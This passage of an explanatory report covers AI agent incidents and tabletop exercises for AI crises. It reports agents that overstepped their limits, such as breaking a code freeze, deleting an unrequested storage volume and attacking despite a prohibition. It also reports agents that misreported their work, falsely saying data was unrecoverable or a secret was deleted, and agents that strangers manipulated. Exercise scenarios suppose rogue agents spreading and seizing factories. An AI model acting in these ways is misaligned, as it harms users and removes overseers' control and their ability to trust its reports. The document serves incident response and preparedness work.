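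Both reviews are about catastrophes, and neither estimates how often accidents like the ones Lemkin and Crane suffered happen. Such accidents could be frequent even if the chance of catastrophe is very small.

### Records of ordinary use

In experiments, agents may recognize that they are being tested. Usage records avoid this problem because the work is real. Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy measured how long Claude Code worked between a person's messages. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. An agent can take many actions in 45 minutes, so a user who checks only at the end may have a lot to review.

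Users interrupt agents in 5% to 9% of turns, but this rate is a poor measure of errors. A user may interrupt because the agent is about to delete something or because she has thought of a better idea. She also can't interrupt a mistake she doesn't see, so the record of an accident like Lemkin's could contain no interruptions.

Calculating a usable error rate requires records of what went wrong and how long the agent ran, and most developers publish very little of either. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. Nearly all the rates in this section therefore concern models from Anthropic and OpenAI, because of how much those two companies and AISI disclose. The lack of rates for other companies' agents is not evidence that they fail less often.

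### Why incident counts are not rates

Recorded AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index* reports, which use data from the public AI Incident Database. These figures cover AI of every kind, including deepfakes and self-driving cars, so only some of the incidents involve agents.

A 55% increase in incidents in a year can't be interpreted without knowing how much the use of AI grew. If use had doubled, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%. The counts also change as people add older cases. Stanford's 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023, but the percentage increase in the following edition implies about 149.

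Counting incidents together can also hide the differences between them, as Martin complained to Scientific American about the summer's test incidents. A database might record a containment failure, an accidental internet connection and a deliberate one as similar entries, even though each would need a different fix.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) sets out what to report after an attack on an AI agent. Two of its authors worked this out using contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry. Investigators need the agent's whole sequence of actions, whereas an incident with an ordinary AI system may involve only one input and one output. The record should include which tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, how much autonomy it had and which other agents it dealt with. Some of these conditions arise only while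 the agent is running, so nobody could have tested for them beforehand.

Ezell and colleagues had made a similar proposal for agent incidents in general, including those caused by prompt injection. They divide causes into three types: features of the system, features of its surroundings, and errors in how the agent interpreted or carried out its task. In the PocketOS case, for example, the overly powerful token was part of the surroundings, while the agent's decision to delete a volume was an error of the third type. Each type of cause requires different evidence to identify, and activity logs are rarely public.

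The experts warned that fuller reports, with a detailed record of an agent's memory and messages, could leak private or commercial information, and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. Fuller reporting is also difficult because a company may delete its logs before it discovers a slow attack. The study is based on expert opinion and has no data on how common such attacks are. According to the study, researchers have published a great many attacks on AI systems, but few have been documented in actual operation. Criminals seem to prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords.

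### Agreement and conflict with the case reports

The experiments support Crane's conclusion that written limits are only advisory. Replit's agent broke a code freeze, and Mythos 5 attacked in three runs despite an explicit prohibition. But the experiment also recorded 22 runs in which the prohibition held. Case reports make written instructions look less effective than they are, because people rarely write about an agent that obeyed.

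Experiments and real use also give reason to distrust what agents report about themselves. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that his data was beyond recovery, and Ash said it had deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 could correctly classify an attack as harmful and then carry it out, so asking an agent in advance whether an action is acceptable is a poor substitute for blocking the action.

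The evidence conflicts more sharply on attackers. In *Agents of Chaos*, strangers manipulated agents with little more than persistence, yet attackers played no part in the five business accidents described earlier. Pustozerova and colleagues' point about cheaper methods may explain this. Another possible explanation is that most business agents deal mainly with their own users, whereas the laboratory agents answered anyone. Victims may also fail to notice a successful manipulation, or prefer not to publicise it, whereas a deleted database is hard to overlook.

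The evidence on how much initiative agents take also conflicts. The laboratory agents kept asking for instructions, but PocketOS's agent deleted a storage volume that nobody had mentioned. Two of the laboratory agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as PocketOS's, so the model alone is unlikely to explain the difference. PocketOS's agent had a specific technical task and faced an obstacle, as did agents in AISI's scenarios and in Chen and colleagues' experiment with impossible repairs. Agents may be less passive and more persistent when their goal is specific rather than open-ended.

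Agents look much safer in usage records than in the case reports, because Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. Most of those calls were presumably actions the user wanted, such as sending an email. The accidents came from the few that nobody wanted, and no published figure shows what share of irreversible calls those were.

It is too early to tell whether the newer Claude models' better test scores carry over to ordinary work. The latest of the five accidents, at PocketOS, involved a Claude model older than any in AISI's comparison.

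## How a tabletop exercise is built and run

A facilitator leads a tabletop exercise to examine how the people responsible for AI agents would respond, whereas case reports and experiments mostly describe what the agents do.

### Discussion exercises and live drills

*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise manual of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), divides exercises into discussion-based and operations-based types. Tabletop exercises are discussion-based, as are seminars, workshops and games. In an operations-based exercise, people carry out the response in real time. A drill practises a single function, such as sending an alert, while a full-scale exercise can involve several agencies moving real staff and equipment. The programme is still active, and in June the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) invited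 public comment on its documentation.

Suppose a company's plan says that the on-call engineer can suspend an AI agent at any hour. In a tabletop exercise, a manager says she would phone the engineer, and the discussion moves on. The exercise may reveal that nobody knows who is on call, but it can't show whether the engineer would wake up and answer. A drill tests this by having the manager make the call at two in the morning while an observer times the answer.

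*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends training staff and holding tabletop exercises before anything more realistic. It uses "test" only for measurable checks of systems, such as whether a chain of phone calls reaches everyone within a set time.

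### Rehearsing a plan and exploring an unknown problem

Grance and colleagues treat a tabletop exercise as a way to check a written plan. The facilitator has a copy of the plan, the players are the people it names, and the organisers decide beforehand how they will judge the results. This approach works well for familiar emergencies such as a power failure in a data centre.

For newer problems there may be no plan to check. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran exercises for RAND, an American research organisation, on crises caused by advanced AI. They argue in *Infinite Potential* that games are useful when researchers don't yet know which factors matter or how they affect each other. Their exercises were meant to find out what players needed to know, what capabilities they wished they had, and what plans they wanted written.

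The purpose of an exercise affects how to interpret its findings. If no participant can say who may switch off an agent, a rehearsal has shown that the plan has a gap or that staff have not learned it. In an exploratory exercise, where there is no plan yet, the same finding is one of the first things for a future plan to cover. A company that uses AI agents may fall between these cases if it has a plan for attacks by hackers but has never asked whether that plan covers its own software acting with a valid password.

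### From war games to "The Day After"

Tabletop exercises share much of their method with military wargaming, which NATO's wargaming handbook calls "certainly not a new discipline". The handbook's chapters on design, development, execution, and analysis and reporting closely match the four phases that Grance and colleagues recommend for exercises on computer emergencies.

RAND developed its "Day After" format in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons for the US Air Force. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe four series of exercises with more than 200 participants from the government, Congress, the armed forces, the press and research organisations. Teams of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president and wrote him a memo after each of three steps:

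- "The day of" presented a critical change in the nuclear situation.
- "The day after" followed the use of a nuclear weapon in the same crisis.
- "The day before" went back months or years, to a time when a different policy might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage.

Millot and colleagues had considered other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They could not draw a random sample for a survey, so percentages would have looked more precise than they were. They also rejected a two-sided game, with one team playing the new nuclear power, because each game might have gone differently and been hard to compare. They did not claim that their findings were statistically representative.

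A fixed script makes it easier to compare groups, but the story continues the same way whatever the players decide, so they never learn whether their decision would have worked.

RAND soon applied the format to computer security. Between January and June 1995, senior security officials and executives from telecommunications and computer companies played "The Day After... in Cyberspace", according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996). RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes the scenario as an information-warfare crisis during a regional conflict. By 2006, US federal agencies had to exercise or test their contingency plans and incident response at least once a year, according to Grance and colleagues.

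### The "Day After" format for AI

RAND's current version for AI lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who do not need to prepare. A facilitator leads the discussion and dedicated note-takers record it. The exercise has two turns, or stages, and the scenario moves forward in time between them.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, using invented intelligence reports and public information. The players ask questions, then discuss their objectives, possible actions and the likely consequences. The second turn opens with another briefing, in which the crisis has usually worsened or taken an unexpected direction. The players discuss the new situation, then say whether they still agree with their first decisions. Some groups then consider what could have prevented the crisis or reduced the harm, much as the 1993 teams did in "the day before".

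The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Players often act as members of the US National Security Council, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of a post but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it. Smith and colleagues kept the format short so they could repeat it with many different groups. They wanted a broad range of experience because nobody knows what form an AI crisis would take.

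### Choosing the question and the players

The following example is invented. An online shop for kitchen goods uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. At 22:00 on a Friday, the agent starts issuing 60 wrong refunds an hour, each worth $50. Staff notice ten hours later, at 08:00 on Saturday, and need two more hours to find out who may revoke the agent's access to the payment system. By the earlier formula for the cost of an error, the shop loses

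60 × $50 × (10 + 2) = $36,000

The last two hours account for $6,000 of this, which is the cost of unclear authority.

An exercise needs a question narrow enough for one session, such as who may stop the shop's refund agent on a Saturday morning and how staff would reach that person. Whether the shop is ready for an AI incident is too broad. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* advises making objectives specific and measurable, and gives the example of city staff issuing a public alert within 15 minutes of learning about a chemical spill. The shop's objective could be for players to name one person with authority to revoke the agent's access, and one deputy, within ten minutes of the first report.

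The players should be the people who would respond to a real incident. For the shop, that means a finance clerk, the customer-service manager, the IT administrator, and the payments manager or someone who knows her job. For a larger company, Grance and colleagues suggest separate exercises for senior managers and operational staff, because their responsibilities differ, followed by a joint exercise.

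In *AgentBnB*, Anwar and Liu (2025) warn that exercises lose realism when one player has to be the technical lead, the lawyer and the chief executive. This matters less in a very small business, where one person may really have all three jobs.

### Writing the scenario and the injects

The scenario should be short. Grance and colleagues found that players given a long one often spend their time picking it apart, and that people commonly make the mistake of thinking a good scenario must be very detailed. At the start, the shop's players need to know only what the agent does, which systems it can use, and what the clerk has just seen.

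Players should not know the cause of the incident at the start, because staff in a real one would not. Some of what they hear should also be wrong. In Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), for example, an agent at a hotel-booking company changes reservations nobody asked it to change. The players first suspect that a customer's message misled the agent. Then a colleague blames an update from the model's supplier and starts drafting a note to customers. Later evidence suggests that somebody else also had the agent's password. Players know from the rules that some reports will turn out to be wrong, but that the narrator will never mislead them. Any false information therefore comes from a character, and players can question it as they would a colleague's claim.

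Players receive new information as injects. Each inject should force a decision, because otherwise the players can just listen to the story. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* recommends that organisers of live exercises record each inject's sender, recipient, time in the story, expected response and objective. The same list is useful for a tabletop exercise. If the players' response differs from the expected one, the organisers may have found a governance gap, meaning a missing rule, power, channel or responsible person that the response would need.

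The refund exercise could use four injects:

| Time in the story | Inject | Decision it forces | Gap it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 08:00 | The finance clerk reports about 600 refunds overnight, far more than usual. | Is this an incident, and who leads the response? | No escalation threshold, meaning a condition agreed in advance for moving an incident to a higher level of response |
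| 08:20 | The customer-service manager says the refunds are probably for a kettle that the shop recalled on Friday. | Should the agent keep running while somebody checks? | No rule on stopping an agent before the cause is known |
| 08:50 | The IT administrator can revoke the agent's access, but believes that only the payments manager may order it. She is on a flight. | Who decides in her absence? | No deputy, or no written record of who has the authority |
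| 10:00 | The agent's access is gone. Genuine refunds have stopped too, and customers are asking about money they did not expect. | Who answers them, and who may switch the agent back on? | Nobody responsible for telling customers, and no conditions for a restart |

The explanation at 08:20 is false, because the recall covers only 40 orders. The players can discover this by asking how many kettles the shop sold. While they discuss it, the shop loses another $1,000 for every 20 minutes that pass in the story.

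### Running the turns and taking notes

A small business can run such an exercise in an hour. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide for facilitators, suggests ten minutes for the introduction, ten for a first discussion, thirty for the injects and ten to agree on actions. That would give each of the shop's four injects about seven minutes. The guide recommends three to five participants, including the facilitator, who need not be senior or an expert. Players first see the scenario on the day.

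The facilitator starts by explaining that the aim is to find weaknesses in systems and processes without blaming individuals. Otherwise, the clerk in the refund exercise may be reluctant to admit in front of her manager that nobody checks refunds at night. The facilitator also steers the discussion away from how the AI works and asks for details whenever an answer is vague. If a player says "We would check the policy", the Centre suggests asking which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. Similarly, if someone at the shop said that IT would switch the agent off, the facilitator could ask who in IT would do it, using which account and on whose orders.

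The guide includes three ready-made scenarios: a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application with false citations. They deal mainly with what an AI system tells people or recommends. A company whose agent can spend money or change records would need to write its own scenario, although the Centre's timings and questions would still work.

The shop could treat the injects at 08:00 and 08:20 as one turn and those at 08:50 and 10:00 as another. At the end of each turn, the facilitator should ask for a decision and wait for the note-taker to write it down before continuing. Otherwise the players may revise their answer once they learn the recall was a false lead.

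The note-taker should not also be the facilitator, who is busy listening and thinking of the next question. Useful notes cover each decision, who made it, what information the players asked for and which questions nobody could answer. RAND's note-takers also record capabilities that the discussion implied would be useful, even if no player named them. These inferences can be valuable, but another observer might draw different ones, so it helps to keep them separate from what the players said.

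Players do not always follow the script. If they revoke the agent's access at 08:10, the inject at 08:50 no longer makes sense. The Centre advises facilitators to use injects as written, which keeps sessions comparable, but ignoring a good decision would teach players that their choices do not matter. The author can prepare a spare inject, such as the IT administrator reporting that the shop also uses the revoked account to pay its suppliers. Anwar and Liu list predictability among the common weaknesses of scripted exercises, and a few spare injects reduce it with little extra work.

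### Debriefing and writing the after-action report

The debrief takes place as soon as the discussion ends, while the players still remember what confused them. Grance and colleagues suggest asking the players what they did well, where they need more training and which parts of the plan should change. Emergency planners often call this conversation a hotwash. FEMA uses "debrief" for a separate meeting where facilitators and evaluators compare observations without the players.

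The after-action report records the purpose of the exercise, the scenario, who took part, what the observers saw and what they recommend. The Australian guide limits the results to three priority issues and one to three actions on which the organisation could realistically make progress within a few months. That limit seems sensible for a small company, which is more likely to finish a short list of actions than a long one.

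FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) recommends making these actions specific, measurable and time-bound. For example, the shop could decide that by the end of the month the owner will name two people who may revoke the agent's access, and the IT administrator will add their phone numbers to the weekend rota. "Clarify responsibility for the refund agent" would be too vague. According to Anwar and Liu, organisations rarely write lessons down or build them into later training, so somebody also needs to check at the end of the month whether the rota has changed.

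RAND's reports combine the notes from several runs of the same scenario. Analysts look for the questions that the players' decisions depended on, and for the capabilities and plans that different groups asked for. In the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, the researchers made small changes to the scenario and the suggested actions as they learned what produced a better discussion. This probably improved the later sessions, but the groups responded to slightly different material as a result.

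### What the refund exercise tests

The shop's after-action report should not present the $36,000 loss as a finding, because the author chose all four numbers used to calculate it and the exercise can directly test only one of them.

| Quantity | Value in the story | Does the exercise test it? | A better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds per hour | 60 | No | The payment system's limits and the agent's normal workload |
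| Value of each refund | $50 | No | The shop's sales records |
| Time to notice | 10 hours | No, because play begins when the clerk notices | A trial with fake refunds in a copy of the system |
| Time to find who may revoke access | 2 hours | Partly, through the players' answers | An unannounced drill on a Saturday |

In the script, the agent loses its access at 10:00 whatever the players decide. The useful result is the players' answer about who may revoke that access. The estimated loss falls to $30,750 if they immediately agree on a deputy who could do it within 15 minutes, and rises to $48,000 if they conclude that nobody could act until the payments manager lands at 14:00. Both figures are still estimates because no player has actually called anyone.

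The $6,000 attributed to unclear authority also depends on the assumption that someone would have revoked the access at once if the authority had been clear. If the technical work of revoking it takes 20 minutes, the shop would have lost $1,000 of that amount anyway. The total could also be smaller because some customers may return the money.

The shop loses five times as much before anyone notices the problem as afterwards. The players could spend the whole session improving a phone list that would save at most $6,000. An alarm that alerted staff after one hour would save $27,000, even if they still needed two hours to find the right person. To get the players to discuss this delay in noticing, an organiser can start the story at midnight on Friday and ask who would be looking at the refund total. If nobody would look before 08:00 on Monday, the ten hours in the scenario were optimistic,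 and the estimated loss is $180,000.

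## Exercises with government officials

Officials in the United States and Europe have rehearsed major AI crises. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario, players acting as the president's senior advisers respond to a deadly cyberattack and later learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The think tank IST built an exercise around unclear intelligence about a loss of control at an AI company. In exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, officials responded to criminals misusing an AI model that the officials' own government had funded.

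### The players in "Robot Insurgency"

Beginning in spring 2025, RAND ran the scenario four times over two months in the two-turn "Day After" format, with different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, and recommended a response to the president. Smith and colleagues expect US policy on advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, because the technology's effects could be very large but are hard to specify in advance.

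| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

RAND classified 17 of the 50 players as current or former officials. Eleven of them took part in the fourth run, the only one that comes close to a rehearsal by the people who would manage a real crisis. Most players in the third run were junior analysts.

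RAND invited officials from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials among them included deputy secretaries from several administrations. In two runs, some players had direct experience of the posts they played. RAND looked first for people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that advanced AI might affect and people who had shown an interest in the subject. The players therefore probably knew more about AI than a real Principals Committee would.

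### The two turns

The first turn is set in late 2025 or early 2026. An attack on cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software, such as self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world, but the government can't establish who is responsible. The players must still decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack. They can consider military action against suspected states or shutting down digital systems.

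In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players reconsider their earlier recommendations and decide what to do next.

RAND wanted the scenario to cover both the risk that a state directs AI agents to carry out a cyberattack and the risk that agents carry one out with nobody directing them. The first turn is compatible with either, so only the second turn is clearly about agents acting on their own.

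### Why the response depended on the attacker

In every run, the players discussed who had carried out the attack and whether China was involved. They favoured very different responses depending on the answer:

- If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from acting elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
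- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

Smith and colleagues describe these responses as mutually exclusive. The first conflicts most sharply with the other two, because a government can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation on computer security. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue agent differ in urgency and method, but both need China's help.

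Suppose the president's advisers put the chance that China attacked at 50%, terrorists at 20% and a rogue agent at 30%. Mobilising against China and asking for its help would then each have a 50% chance of being right. Ruling out China would settle that choice, even if nobody could yet tell whether terrorists or a rogue agent were responsible. Ruling out terrorists would help much less, because the chance that China was responsible would rise only to 62.5% (50 out of the remaining 80).

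Players also wanted a way to tell whether an attack by AI was deliberate or accidental, because knowing the agents' origin would not always be enough to choose a response. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese company, for example, investigators would trace the attack to China, but the appropriate response would be closer to the one for a rogue agent.

RAND withheld the attacker's identity and made that uncertainty part of the decisions in the first turn, so the players predictably discussed attribution. Their preferred responses also conflicted, which is more informative because the scenario did not require it.

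The second turn gave players the answer, so the exercise did not test whether investigators could find it within a week. After the Hugging Face break-in, no one identified OpenAI's agents for about a week, and OpenAI then did so from its own records. Investigators might need far longer if the owner was hostile or had not noticed that its agents were gone.

### Actions worth taking whatever the cause

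Because attribution might take time, the players looked for actions that would make sense whoever had attacked. They called these "no-regret" options and identified three:

- Strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, such as those for command and communications.
- Isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised.
- Prepare plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

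An action is "no-regret" if the choice to take it doesn't depend on the attacker's identity, but it can still do harm. Suppose a data centre holds both a suspected agent and a hospital's patient records. Isolating the data centre would contain the agent whether a state, a terrorist group or nobody was directing it, but would also cut the hospital off from its records. The players recognised this problem and asked for estimates of the economic and social side effects of emergency measures.

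They were nevertheless willing to accept considerable disruption. In all four runs they worried that more attacks would follow, and this uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action. A better estimate of which systems were still vulnerable might have made them more cautious about shutting things down.

Better defences and written plans can be in place before a crisis, but the government can isolate a compromised data centre only during one. The players doubted that it would know which data centre to isolate or have the means to do it.

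### The capabilities and plans players lacked

The players wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they were unsure whether the United States could. The government would need to know which robots, drones and vehicles were in use and where. It would also need help from the companies that make and operate them, and some of those companies are abroad because many of the machines are imported. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines, since it was unclear how to shut down a system that an attacker had already compromised.

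Infrastructure posed a similar problem. The players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable systems before the attacker reached them, but had no list of which ones to disconnect first. They used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors instead. A sector such as energy or health care is too large to disconnect, so a usable list would have to name particular systems and the people able to disconnect them.

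They also lacked the means to quickly assess how dangerous an unfamiliar AI system was, trace its origin and develop countermeasures. Some suggested that the government build its own team, and others preferred an arrangement with AI companies, which employ most of the specialists. In either case, the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the agents were doing.

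Smith and colleagues report that many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the second turn because the agents had already spread so far. The players therefore put most weight on preparation. They asked for backups that could restart finance, food supply and health care, and for a detailed plan, written before any crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems.

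The players also wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. They asked for rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, and for some understanding of its motives. They worried that other states might exploit the crisis and wanted ways to deter them.

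Some of these wishes conflict. In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted a plan to continue developing it during the attack. But that work needs data centres, and the players also wanted to isolate any that might be compromised. A plan would have to specify which data centres would keep running and who would check that they were safe.

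### Findings from all four runs and from only some

Smith and colleagues give the number of runs for many of their findings, though not for all.

| Topic | Runs in which players raised it |
|---|---|
| Who attacked, and whether China was involved | All four |
| Whether more attacks would follow | All four |
| How to shut down selected machines and protect infrastructure | All four |
| How to counterattack against the rogue agents | All four |
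| Backup systems for critical infrastructure | All four |
| International cooperation, and a private channel to China about rogue AI | All four |
| Continued AI development for cyber defence | All four, though not necessarily every player |
| Public reaction and what to tell people | Two |
| Security and civil rights problems with shutdown switches | Two |
| Communications that the agents could not compromise | One |
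| Analysis of weak points as part of a wider investment in cyber defence | One |
| A priority list of infrastructure, economic side effects, the agents' motives, deterrence, rules of engagement | Not stated |

A topic that came up in all four runs interested both the junior analysts in the third run and the officials in the fourth, so it does not reflect the concerns of only one profession. For topics that came up in one or two runs, Smith and colleagues do not say which runs those were, so readers cannot tell whether officials raised different problems from analysts.

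The number of runs in which a point came up is also a poor guide to its importance. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Yet players in every run recommended responses that required coordination with companies and foreign governments, including China, and they could not have relied on that coordination if the agents could read, block or fake the messages.

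The two groups that discussed the public could not agree on what to ask people to do. Some players thought the threat might justify asking people to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others objected that people might destroy equipment needed to end the crisis, or make the damage worse. Both groups agreed that the government would need a clear message whichever policy it chose.

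The two runs in which players questioned shutdown switches both included a discussion of what could have prevented the crisis. The disadvantages of a switch are easier to see when planning for ordinary times than when facing an attack, when a switch seems an obvious remedy. For instance, a switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city would also be useful to a criminal who learned to use it.

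RAND planned to repeat the scenario and give players some of the capabilities they had asked for, such as rapid attribution. The first four runs showed only that players expected faster attribution to change their decisions, and the new runs could show whether it does.

### A possible loss of control at an AI company

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) left more open at the start of its exercises than RAND did. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise it held on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium on emerging technology at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. The symposium brought together people from government, industry, universities and think tanks, so the players were not necessarily officials.

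The exercise began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Players then received signs of foreign interference and of weaknesses in infrastructure. They also learned that China might have developed artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They had to judge whether the intelligence was reliable, what response would be proportionate, how to contain the problem and what the law allowed.

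Some players represented US bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, and others represented foreign governments, including China's. In "Robot Insurgency", the American players discussed how China might react, but nobody played China. When someone plays China, the other players can misjudge its intentions and then discover their mistake, but the result also depends on how well that person understands Chinese policy.

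One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". RAND's players had reached a similar conclusion, but Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan covering every possible threat and scenario. His doubt is a good reason to start with actions that are useful whatever the cause of the crisis.

According to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), members of IST's working group on AI risk had observed that AI companies and researchers were discussing the details of loss of control while policymakers often did not know what the term meant. IST used this exercise and its second one on loss of control to test that impression, and concluded that there was "a very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences.

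IST has published little evidence for this conclusion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite only the account of the April exercise, and give neither a date nor a scenario for the second exercise. The April account describes players struggling with uncertain information, but does not compare what policymakers and technical experts understood. The players had also heard a presentation of IST's research on AI risks just before the exercise, which could have narrowed any gap in understanding or influenced what they worried about.

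The exercises informed the list of seven warning signs that IST later used to rate the 2026 test incidents. The list also drew on working-group meetings, published research and reports of real deployments.

The chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology describes a gap between government and industry in more detail in the institute's *2025 Annual Report*. In an exercise in the Rocky Mountains in July 2025, leaders of AI companies worked through a crisis with former senior officials and leaders of civil society groups. The organisers made the players rely increasingly on AI tools for their decisions. The industry players expected the officials to use the tools and act decisively, but the officials replied that industry had the expertise and that the tools were unfamiliar and untrustworthy.

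Each side had assumed the other would take the lead. A similar misunderstanding could delay the response to a real loss of control if a company waited for the government to order a shutdown while the government waited for the company's technical advice. The chief executive's letter does not describe the scenario or identify this exercise as one of the two on loss of control, so it is better evidence about how officials and companies cooperate than about loss of control.

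### The European exercises on criminal misuse

The European exercises were about people misusing AI. RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran one in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each exercise. The organisers based the exercises on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

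In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government in the scenario has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. The players could pressure the developer to limit the misuse, but acting against the company would mean admitting that the government had supervised it badly, and would damage a company that the state regards as a strategic asset.

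In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. The government loses most of the influence it had in the first turn, because pressure on FlowGPT's developer does not stop criminals from switching to the new model. The competitor cannot recall downloaded copies or easily monitor how people use them.

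The officials in all three countries discussed how to protect critical infrastructure. Their suggestions ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on important systems. Restricting access makes more sense in the first turn, when its developer still controls the model. Simulated attacks can reveal weaknesses whichever model the criminals use.

The officials also debated whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Sharing it widely could help more countries defend themselves, but might reveal what investigators knew. They found international negotiations too slow for the crisis and wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly. They preferred giving specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk over issuing a general public warning or saying nothing.

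### Why officials debated whether they faced a crisis

The European players spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a more serious version of an everyday problem. Shamir and colleagues attribute this to the lack of escalation thresholds. Criminals already attack companies and public services regularly, and the attacks in the scenario differed mainly in speed and scale.

A gradual increase makes it especially hard to say when a crisis begins. If cyberattacks on a country's hospitals rose by 40% a month from 10 in January, there would be 14 in February, about 20 in March and about 75 in July. The July figure would be alarming, but the percentage increase from June would be the same as in every earlier month. In any month, an official could reasonably argue that the existing agencies should carry on as before.

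The officials also lacked the information to settle the argument. Their national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and infrastructure were to attacks that used AI. The government also could not evaluate FlowGPT independently, so it had to rely on the account of the risks given by the developer, which had an interest in making them appear small.

Political considerations may have prolonged the debate. Declaring a crisis would have drawn attention to the government's support for FlowGPT, so treating the attacks as routine was more comfortable. But the officials also saw that a crisis could bring the money and political will for lasting improvements, which would have been a reason to declare one. Shamir and colleagues do not say how far either consideration affected the players' judgment.

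The players in "Robot Insurgency" did not need this debate, because their scenario began with 26 deaths and attacks around the world. They could start by asking who was responsible.

### The scenarios compared

| | "Robot Insurgency" | IST's April exercise | European exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled at the start | A deadly attack has happened | Very little | Criminals are misusing a known model |
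| Uncertain at the start | Who attacked | Whether an AI company has lost control of its system | Whether the misuse amounts to a crisis |
| Later development | Uncontrolled AI agents are responsible | Signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough | An open-weight rival appears |
| Main concern | Agents acting on their own, confirmed in the second turn | Possible loss of control, combined with rivalry between states | People misusing AI, in both turns |
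| Prominent in the discussion | Attribution and conflicting responses | Whether to trust the intelligence, and how far to go | Crisis thresholds and dependence on the developer |

In both exercises, the players spent much of their time on whatever the scenario had left uncertain. RAND's American players wanted better attribution because they did not know who had attacked, and the European players wanted thresholds because they did not know how serious their situation was. Comparing the exercises therefore can't show whether a government should work on attribution or thresholds first. If RAND Europe had hidden the criminals' identity and opened with 26 deaths, its players might well have asked for better attribution.

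The American and European players all wanted a way to assess AI systems without relying entirely on the developers, faster information from companies, a better idea of which infrastructure was vulnerable, and international arrangements that would work at short notice. Because these needs came up under both designs, they are less likely to result from one scenario. However, both sets of exercises used RAND's format and concerned cyberattacks, so the agreement is not fully independent.

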